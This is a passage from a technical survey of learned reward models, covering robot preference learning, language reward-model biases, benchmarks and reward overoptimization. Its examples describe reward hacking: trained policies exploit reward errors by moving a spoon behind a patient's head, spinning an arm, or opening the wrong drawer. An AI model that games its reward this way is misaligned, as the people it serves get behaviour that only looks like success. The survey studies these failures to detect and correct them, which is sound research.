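| Learned return, policy trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned return, policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True return, policy trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True return, policy trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
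| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

In every task, the learned reward scores the worse policy higher, so the fault lies in the reward.

The Feeding robot moves its spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The true reward rises as the spoon gets closer to the mouth, but nearly all the training trajectories stay in front of the face. If we write positions in front of the mouth as negative numbers, a spoon that moves from −30 cm to 0 gets closer to the mouth, and its signed position also rises. The reward model learned to reward the signed position. At 20 cm behind the mouth, the spoon is as far away as it was at −20 cm, yet the learned reward is higher than at the mouth. If only 2% of test pairs include a spoon that goes past the mouth, a model with this error can still rank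 the other 98% correctly.

In Reacher, the arm folds up and spins. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it also gave a small positive weight to joint speed, which correlated slightly with reward in the training data. A weight of 0.1 adds at most 0.5 per step while speeds stay below 5, but at a speed of 50 it adds 5, which can outweigh the rest of the reward. The Itch Scratching policy turns the last section of the robot's arm in circles near the itch, partly because the model rewarded movement of two joints and partly because of the same sign error as in Feeding.

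More comparisons did not reliably help. As the Reacher dataset grew from 780 comparisons to 52,326, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% and the success rate from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, shows why the last step of the test is necessary. With 52,326 comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward had a true return of 1,237, against 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward still scored the better policy higher, at 816 against 191, so the poor result came from reinforcement learning failing to find the better behavior. With only 780 comparisons, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher. Tien and colleagues attribute the improvement with more comparisons to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received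 as an input.

### Distractors, noise and missing inputs

The researchers then varied the inputs, the raters and the network. Distractor features are inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as the joint speeds in Reacher. Removing more of them improved the policy in Reacher. It did not help in Feeding, because there the model misused an input that does affect the reward, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

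When simulated raters answered with Bradley-Terry noise, about 3% of their labels were wrong. The reward model's test accuracy was no lower than with error-free labels, but the policies trained on it did far worse. The same happened when raters made no mistakes but skipped every pair in which both trajectories were poor. The reward model then had no comparisons between poor trajectories, which a policy often produces during training.

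To find where label noise made the learned reward less accurate, Tien and colleagues used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states and actions. On the reward model's training data in Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165). It was further away on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130).

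A reward model can fail without inputs that a policy doesn't need. When the Feeding reward model received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and it succeeded 4% of the time. When the reward model received that information, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. (This is well above the 60% in the table, probably because the experiment used a larger network.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

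Increasing the network's size steadily improved performance in Feeding with the largest dataset. It did not reliably help in Reacher, and it made results worse with small datasets. In Itch Scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The model had all the inputs needed to determine this, but performance improved sharply only when the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

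Validation accuracy predicted policy quality poorly throughout. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. As in an ordinary held-out test, the validation trajectories came from the same source as the training data, a mixture of skilled and random actions, and not from the optimized policy.

Two remedies failed. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate how far the policy had moved from the training data, and subtracted a penalty based on its output. This worsened performance, apparently because the policy also exploited the classifier's errors. They also added comparisons of the policy's own trajectories over 50 rounds, but the policy still performed poorly, even though the reward model's accuracy stayed high.

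### Better than the best demonstration

Extrapolation sometimes works. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained reward models on poor demonstrations and got policies better than any of them. Their method, T-REX, fits a reward to ranked demonstrations with the Bradley-Terry loss, then trains a policy on that reward. For each of eight Atari games, they used 12 recordings of a program that was still learning to play. Ranking 12 recordings takes at most 66 comparisons. For most games, T-REX drew about 6,000 pairs of short clips from the recordings and labeled each clip by the rank of its recording.

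The new policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It averaged 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, a racing game where the best demonstration scored 84. Each result is the best of three training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. In the eighth game, Hero, the policy scored zero, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

Brown and colleagues also tested the rewards without optimization. They collected trajectories much better than the demonstrations and plotted each one's predicted return against its true return. The two agreed well in five games, all of which T-REX had played better than the demonstrator. In Pong, the learned reward favored long rallies that nobody won. In Q\*bert, the predictions were poor, but the policy scored 32,346, against 800 for the best demonstration. It did this by repeatedly luring an enemy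 off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in no demonstration. A high true score therefore doesn't prove that the learned reward extrapolates well.

How the researchers generated trajectories probably doesn't explain why T-REX succeeded where Tien and colleagues' reward models failed. In Reacher, Tien and colleagues also tried recordings of a policy at successive stages of training, as Brown and colleagues had done, and the results were no better.

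The shape of the true reward matters more. In HalfCheetah, the worst demonstrations showed a robot crawling at various speeds, and the best of these demonstrations covered a distance of 12.5. The rankings favored faster crawling, and the policy crawled 46.9. Faster was still better beyond the range of the demonstrations. In Feeding, moving the spoon forward is better only until it reaches the mouth, and few comparisons showed what happens after that.

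Brown and colleagues also removed some misleading cues and built in correct assumptions. They hid the score and the number of lives on the screen so the reward model could not use them. In most games, they paired clips so that the one from the better recording never started earlier than the other, which encourages a reward that grows as the game progresses. For the robots, they added a hand-written penalty on effort.

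T-REX failed where the best behavior involved several goals or a change of direction. In another test, with recordings of human beginners, it beat the best player in three games but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms. Pac-Man. Like Hero, those two games involve mazes and competing objectives. With Ant, a four-legged robot, the best of the stronger demonstrations covered a distance of 54.6, while T-REX's policy covered only 7.3.

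T-REX tolerated noisy rankings well. When crowdworkers ranked the Atari recordings, their majority answers matched the true ranking on 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. Tien and colleagues found that far fewer errors caused serious harm. The tasks and datasets differ, so neither study gives a general limit on how much noise is acceptable.

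A theorem makes the conditions more precise. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, consider a learned reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. The learned policy is sure to beat the demonstrations on average if

$$J^*-J_{\text{demo}}\;>\;\epsilon_\Phi+\frac{2\,\epsilon_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

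$J^*$ is the best achievable true return, and $J_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrations' average return. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how much the learned policy's discounted feature totals differ from those of the best policy, and $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest error of 0.01, the last term is 2, so the condition requires the demonstrations to fall short of the best return by more than 2. If the error reaches 1 in a single region, such as the space behind a patient's head, the shortfall must exceed 200. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and nobody can check it from the comparisons alone, because $\epsilon_{\max}$ includes states that no demonstration reached. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that T-REX optimizes a fixed reward, so its policy can enter such states.

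### Ripples, colors and stated reasons

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid-world tasks in which a misleading cue accompanies success. In three of them, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, but an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the cue is reliable in 90% of training cases but not in the test. For example, most keys are yellow in training, but keys and other objects can be any color in the test.

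The study compared its own method, IMPEC, with ordinary preference learning and two active methods covered earlier, information gain and volume removal. IMPEC chooses the recording whose place in the ranking would be most informative and inserts it into a single ordered list. If raters prefer A to B and B to C, IMPEC adds the preference for A over C without another query. The list also links all the recordings in the comparison graph.

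In the simplest water task, IMPEC's policies averaged a return of 18.1 over five runs (standard deviation 2.2). Ordinary preference learning averaged 12.9 (standard deviation 8.2), and information gain averaged 7.3. Most of the difference came from how many runs learned the wrong cue. IMPEC had the highest average in five of the six tasks, but with only five runs the statistical evidence is weak. Every method did badly when the agent had to find a door that was usually in the upper wall during training. IMPEC may also be sensitive to raters' mistakes, since one wrong placement produces many wrong preferences. The experiments had little noise, so they did little to test this.

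Another remedy is to ask raters for reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every comparison shows a robot with a large red box and a small blue one, and the rater always prefers that it pick up the large box. More comparisons of this kind could never determine whether size or color matters, but the rater can add "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns this reason into a direction in the reward model's feature space. Training then makes features along that direction account for the preference and limits how much other features can contribute.

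Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated tasks where object size determined the preference, then swapped the colors. The method was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives. The benefit depends on the rater naming the feature that matters, and the reason for one choice may not show how the rater values other features.

### Robometer's training pairs

*GIFT* (2026) notes that learned rewards may also respond unpredictably to objects absent from training. Recent robot reward models therefore learn from much more varied data. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces Robometer, a model that predicts from video how far a robot has progressed with a written instruction. It builds on a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and its training data include over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot.

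Its comparisons need no new human judgments. Some pair a success with a failure at the same task. Others pair a video that matches the instruction with a video of a different task. The rest pair a recording with a partly reversed copy, in which the robot appears to undo its work.

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on videos from three universities. None of the compared models had trained on the scenes, and some of the videos showed unfamiliar robots. The test measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts, and the score was the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean 82% correct if there were no ties. The strongest competing model, RoboReward-4B, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's smaller dataset, so its larger dataset explains only part of its lead.

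Testing only on successful videos would have missed an important weakness in a version of Robometer trained only to predict progress, without comparisons. This version was almost as good as the full model at giving rising scores to successful attempts, with a correlation with time of 0.93 compared with 0.94. But its ranking score for attempts of different quality was only 0.31.

The researchers then left out one kind of pair at a time. The table gives the ranking score and the average gap between the final rewards of successes and failures.

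| Training pairs | Ranking, new real scenes | Success–failure gap, new real scenes | Ranking, unseen simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.643 | 0.320 | 0.919 |
| Without different-quality pairs | 0.585 | 0.235 | 0.890 |
| Without different-task pairs | 0.560 | 0.260 | 0.903 |
| Without reversed videos | 0.480 | 0.150 | 0.815 |

Removing the reversed videos hurt the results most, cutting the gap by more than half. Expert recordings rarely show a robot undoing its work, but a policy in training often undoes its work, and the reversed pairs supply examples of this. The robot, objects and camera are also the same within each pair, so none of these can explain the preference.

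Robometer's rewards also worked in reinforcement learning on a physical arm. Success at moving a bowl from a dish rack to a table rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the rewards. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

### The wrong drawer

Training can raise a robot's success rate while also making a particular error more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with Robometer's rewards to open the middle one of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training with RoboReward-8B caused the same problem. With the simulator's true completion signal as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer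 failures rose from 8% to 24% after training with Robometer, but only to 10% after training with the true signal.

Before training, Robometer had seemed accurate because it scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, it did so only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. The average hid this problem because wrong-drawer failures were only 17% of all failures, and the figure for the rest was about 91%.

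The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, given in the first section, explains why training turned weak attempts into both successes and wrong-drawer failures. An outcome becomes more common when its reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Most early attempts achieved little and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored higher. Luo and colleagues applied this rule to a second task, stacking a cube next to a decoy, and predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

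Comparing the learned scores of two policies, as Tien and colleagues do, would have exposed the drawer problem in one experiment but not in another. In the first, Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 for the policy trained on Robometer and by 0.062 for the policy trained on the true reward, even though the latter policy succeeded at least as often. In the second, which began from a different starting policy, the increases were 0.061 and 0.056, too close to distinguish, yet wrong-drawer failures still rose more for the policy trained on Robometer. An engineer should therefore count each kind of failure separately and compare the counts with those of a policy trained on the true reward.

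Luo and colleagues corrected the reward by redrawing each video so that every object not named in the instruction stayed in its original position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with the true signal. The correction needs no new labels, but it requires a way to redraw the scene, which a simulator provides.

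## Testing on unjudged responses in language models

In a robotics experiment, a simulator can supply the true reward, but nobody can compute the true reward for a language model's response, such as a letter of condolence. Engineers can instead use the reward model to score responses that no rater has seen and look for patterns in the scores that people would reject. They can also collect comparisons that differ from the training data in a known way and measure the reward model's accuracy on them.

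### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced *exhaustive token search* in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000, including words, parts of words, pieces of computer code and emoji. Preference datasets contain few one-word answers, so nearly all of these scores are extrapolations.

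One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The model built on Gemma gave some of its highest scores to forms of "love", while the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, with a score of 3.4. The Gemma-based model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest. The Llama-based model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code, but it gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score of all, −11.3. Christian and colleagues think this happens because words for minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe responses that raters rejected. If few preferred responses contain the same word, a reward model can learn to penalize the word itself.

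Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, five models still favored common words when the prompt asked for the greatest thing, and eight did when it asked for the worst. A word's frequency doesn't affect whether it is a good answer, so the preference may be left over from pretraining.

The ten models agreed more about the tokens if they had the same base model (the language model from which training started) or were close together on the RewardBench leaderboard. In a joint analysis, leaderboard position accounted for most of the agreement that the base model had seemed to explain, so finding out what the base model contributes required an experiment.

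### Llama, Gemma and the words they favor

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. *Agency* words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, and *communion* words, such as "love" and "friendship", concern relationships. The same ten reward models ranked these words as answers to 54 versions of the prompt, half of which asked for the best thing and half for the worst.

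When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. A general tendency to rank certain words highly would have raised them under both kinds of prompt, so the models do seem to differ in what they treat as good. The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$ = 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks were normally distributed, a random draw from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

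The researchers found the same difference in the language models themselves. Reversing the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward that would turn one language model into another, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, plus a constant for each prompt. On its own, this ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted it by the average probability:

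$$\tfrac12(p+q)(\log q-\log p),$$

where $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. If Llama answers "Freedom" 40% of the time and Gemma 5%, the score is 0.47. A token with probabilities of $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-15}$ has a much larger ratio, but its score is practically zero.

In a comparison of a 3-billion-parameter Llama with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens. A formatting mark had the lowest score, and "Love" had the second lowest. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of models in a repeat of the comparison, which included models with up to 70 billion parameters. The gap usually grew with model size. The two small models also ranked agency and communion words differently before any instruction tuning, so the difference arose during pretraining.

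### How far more comparisons reduce the gap

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from these two small language models, using the same comparisons and settings for both. On the Skywork collection of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed early on, and stayed about the same from roughly a third of the way through training. The Gemma-based model came to score agency words such as "choice" higher, and the Llama-based model came to score communion words such as "families" higher, but the gap never closed.

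Across datasets of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, larger datasets left smaller gaps, and mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The source of the comparisons mattered little. However, reward models built on Qwen, a third family, favored communion words even more strongly than Gemma-based ones, and 100,000 comparisons did not close their gap with either of the other families. Another pair of reward models, called GRMs, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and this term may also preserve the base model's leanings.

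These results suggest that when the comparisons do not determine a score, it comes from the model's starting point. In the earlier example with separately stored scores, the pairs containing A and C each kept their initial average score. A language reward model starts from pretrained weights and features, so the undetermined directions keep what pretraining put there. Every member of an ensemble with the same base model would inherit this.

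The gap does not show which model is wrong. People disagree about whether love or freedom is the greater good, and a preference shared by all base models would produce no gap.

### Whether one-word answers are a fair test

The prompts ask for one word, so a one-word answer is a proper response, and scoring the whole vocabulary avoids having to choose which responses to sample. But few real prompts can be answered in one word, and a trained policy will hardly ever use most of the vocabulary, such as fragments of code, as an answer, however the reward model ranks it. The top of the ranking matters more. For Gemma-based models, the ten highest-ranked tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models.

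In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. They found similar patterns, described in the later paper as preliminary evidence that the results extend to longer text. The researchers trained reward models but no policies, so the effect on a policy is only inferred from the top-ranked words. Exhaustive token search is therefore best for finding suspicious preferences. An engineer who finds one can write full-length responses that differ in that respect and ask raters to compare them.

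### Four responses, each best for one prompt

Raters' preferences also depend on what the user needs. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,097 items to test whether reward models account for this. For each item, language models wrote four responses to the same request in very different styles. One item asks what armed robbery is, with responses including a terse legal definition and a long, chatty explanation. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each response, designed to make that response the best of the four. The legal definition suits someone drafting court documents, and the chatty explanation suits someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

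Each response is best for exactly one of the four prompts, so a reward model cannot do well by always preferring one style. Any ranking that ignores the prompt gets 50% of pairs right and picks the best response 25% of the time. The table compares this baseline with some of the 24 reward models tested. The last column shows how often a model ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt.

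| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen | Same ranking for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fixed ranking | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging each response good or bad | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |

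The best result, 49.27%, came from a language model with 235 billion parameters, but an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model did almost as well and was far more consistent. Some of the large models' inconsistency may come from the order of the responses rather than the wording, because Zhou and Li shuffled the four responses before a model ranked them.

Language models wrote all the prompts and responses and did most of the quality control, though the researchers inspected a fifth of the items by hand. People may therefore not always choose the intended response. Testing people on the same items would show how far 49% is from a realistic ceiling.

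### From one preference dataset to another

Another test is to train a reward model on one preference dataset and measure its accuracy on others. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* does this for *weak-to-strong* training, in which a small teacher model learns from the original labels and then labels new pairs to train a larger student model. This imitates a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The table gives the accuracy of 8-billion-parameter Llama students trained by a 1-billion-parameter teacher. The last row, calculated from the datasets' length statistics, shows how often the preferred response is longer.

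| Training data | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 68.9% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 70.3% | 62.7% | 76.7% |
| None: choose the longer response | 56% | 59% | 56% |

The student trained on HelpSteer3 did worse on Anthropic Helpful than always choosing the longer response. The student trained on Anthropic Helpful did much better on HelpSteer3, at 68.9%. One possible reason is that Anthropic Helpful provided more than six times as many training pairs. The two datasets also differ in style. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens, and Anthropic Helpful's average 56.

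Most of the loss in accuracy came from training and testing on different datasets, rather than from the weak labels. A student trained on HelpSteer3's original labels reached 61.0% accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, while one trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels reached 72.6%. Across all the transfers, models trained on another dataset's original labels were on average 5.2 points less accurate than models trained on the test dataset's labels. Learning from a weak teacher lowered accuracy by a further 0.2 to 2.8 points, depending on the method.

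The method with the smallest loss, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its internal features move away from those of the pretrained model. It raised the HelpSteer3 student's accuracy to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful and 77.6% on HelpSteer3 itself. A student trained with ANCHOR also chose the best of four UltraFeedback responses 2.2 points more often than one given ordinary weak-to-strong training. But a Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%.

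If the pretrained features lean toward agency or communion, a method that stays close to those features could preserve the leaning, as may have happened with the GRMs. An engineer who uses such a method should test for both.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

A policy trained by DPO is also an *implicit* reward model, since its probabilities, relative to the reference policy's, define a reward. An *explicit* reward model, with its own final layer, can learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found the two kinds about equally accurate on held-out data like the training data, where the explicit model was more accurate 52% of the time. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit models' accuracy fell by 3% on average and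 7% at most.

One explanation was that an implicit model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them, which is harder. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. These are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct cycles from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, although it could not generate any correct cycles.

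Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each model learns about words that are missing from the comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the answer "Yes" to "No", and we then test "Sure" against "Nope". Let $h$ be the features that the language model computes, and assume that training does not change them. One small training step changes the explicit reward of "Sure" in proportion to

$$h_{\text{Sure}}\cdot\big(h_{\text{Yes}}-h_{\text{No}}\big).$$

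If the features of "Sure" resemble those of "Yes" more than those of "No", its reward rises.

The implicit reward depends on the probability of the next token, which the language model computes from a separate list of output weights $u$ for each token. For one-word answers, the reward gap in the training pair is

$$\beta\,(u_{\text{Yes}}-u_{\text{No}})\cdot h_{\text{prompt}}+\text{constant},$$

so training changes only the weights for "Yes" and "No". The weights for "Sure" and "Nope" stay where they were, and the two answers remain tied. Razin and colleagues prove that under these conditions an implicit model's accuracy on unseen words is exactly 50%, however good the features are.

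With longer responses, an implicit reward model can do worse than guessing. Words that fit the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so raising the reward of a preferred response can lower the reward of its paraphrase. In one experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, using four agreeing and four disagreeing responses. Both kinds of model ranked these responses perfectly. On reworded versions, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%.

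They also trained both kinds on real datasets, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
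| RewardMATH | Math from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better with new wording, as the theory predicts, but even their accuracy fell by almost nine points when the UltraFeedback responses were reworded or translated. Implicit models trained on UltraFeedback did better on math and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. Neither kind of model, when trained on math, did much better than guessing on chat and code. An engineer choosing between the two kinds therefore needs to know whether to expect a change in wording or in subject.

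*RMGAP* also tests an explicit and an implicit model from the Tulu 3 project, both with 8 billion parameters. The explicit model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the implicit one 55.4%, only a little better than a fixed ranking.

### What reward models memorize

A high held-out score can also come from a shortcut that works only within one dataset. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for such shortcuts in PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, and in a second dataset, COMMUNITY. For each dataset, they trained a separate copy of the same reward model on each of 25 random subsets, so that every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from 5. A pair's *counterfactual memorization* is the average probability the model gives to the rater's choice when the pair was in the training data, minus the average when it was not.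 If the two averages are 0.95 and 0.40, the difference is 0.55, and the model could predict that choice only after seeing it.

The researchers then checked which properties of a pair predicted memorization. In PRISM, where the responses come from 21 language models, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written each response. The reward models had learned to give higher scores to responses in the style of models that raters usually liked. When a rater preferred a response from a less popular model, the reward model often had to memorize that choice. Scoring by style raises accuracy on an ordinary held-out test, because the same 21 models wrote the test responses. It helps little in best-of-n selection, where one policy writes all the candidates.

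In COMMUNITY, each rater chose among responses from a single language model, so the reward models could not use that shortcut. Memorization was instead high for raters with at most a secondary education. These raters did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The reward models had apparently learned something specific to that wave.

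On unseen pairs, the reward models relied too much on simple rules, such as preferring longer responses and ones that comply with the request. They predicted raters' choices well when the preferred response followed these rules, but tended to memorize the exceptions. In PRISM, the exceptions included refusals and very short answers, some only one word long. Exhaustive token search therefore scores a kind of response on which reward models generalize poorly.

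These are associations, and Verhoeven and colleagues did not alter the responses to test for causes. Each held-out average comes from only five training runs. The main experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model, though a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

### Building a test set

A practical test set changes one thing at a time. Switching to another public dataset rarely does this, so an engineer can instead collect new pairs under the original instructions.

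| What changes | How to build the test | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the responses | Keep all responses from some language models out of training | A preference for a familiar model's style |
| Wording | Paraphrase or translate both responses | Reliance on particular words |
| The user's need | Reuse the same responses with prompts that suit each in turn | A fixed preference that ignores the prompt |
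| Subject | Have the same raters compare responses on a new topic | Features that the training pairs never varied |
| A usual cue | Choose pairs in which raters prefer the shorter response or a refusal | Rules about length or compliance |
| Raters | Keep one group of raters out of training | Habits of the group that supplied the labels |

The engineer should report each row separately. With 400 pairs in a row and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a 10-point drop from the ordinary held-out score but not a 3-point one.

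Each result also needs something to compare it with. A simple rule, such as choosing the longer response, gives a minimum that any useful reward model should beat. A reward model trained on comparisons from the new setting indicates how much accuracy is achievable there, and the rate at which two raters agree helps to explain why that may be well below 100%. Training a second reward model on the same comparisons, but from a different base model, is also useful. Responses on which the two models disagree are good candidates for new queries, because the existing comparisons probably don't determine how to judge them. The models may still share an error where they agree, as members of an ensemble can.

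A reward model that passes every row can still fail when it has to choose among many responses. In *RMGAP*, accuracy fell from 70% on pairs to 49% with four candidates, and real selection often uses dozens. If a language model labeled the test pairs, a pass may mean only that the two models make the same mistakes. Even with human labels, a pass shows only agreement with those raters, and other people may rank freedom and love differently. The test responses also come from existing models, while training a policy on the reward will push it toward new responses that score higher.

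## Optimizing against the model without leaving the covered region

Suppose raters compare 21 responses to one prompt with the same standard response. They judge response A 400 times and prefer it 292 times, so its best-fitting reward is 1.0 above the standard. Each of the other 20 gets only five comparisons, and all 20 are exactly as good as the standard. Each has a 19% chance of winning at least four of its five comparisons, and the chance that at least one does so is 98%. Four wins out of five give a score of $\log(4/1)\approx1.4$, which is higher than A's, so choosing the response with the highest score almost always means choosing one that was lucky.

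Training a policy on a reward model amplifies the model's errors of every kind, including systematic ones. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) points out that a preference model's errors don't average out under optimization, because optimization favors the responses that the model overrates.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the gold reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses without noise, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model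 and tracked the gold reward.

They plotted the gold reward against distance from the starting policy, measured by the KL divergence. For best-of-n selection, no experiment is needed to find this distance. A response that outscores a share $u$ of the starting policy's responses becomes $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

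With $n=16$, a response at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, and the best response becomes 16 times as likely. The divergence is $2.77-0.94\approx1.8$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It grows slowly with $n$, reaching 5.9 nats at $n=1{,}000$ and 10 nats at $n=60{,}000$.

With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, two simple curves fitted the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

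Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of a KL penalty. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then confirmed it at $n=60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size.

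Random noise alone would not explain the fall in gold reward. Suppose the learned score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. As the score rises, the gold reward then still rises on average, by half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to leaving the region of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

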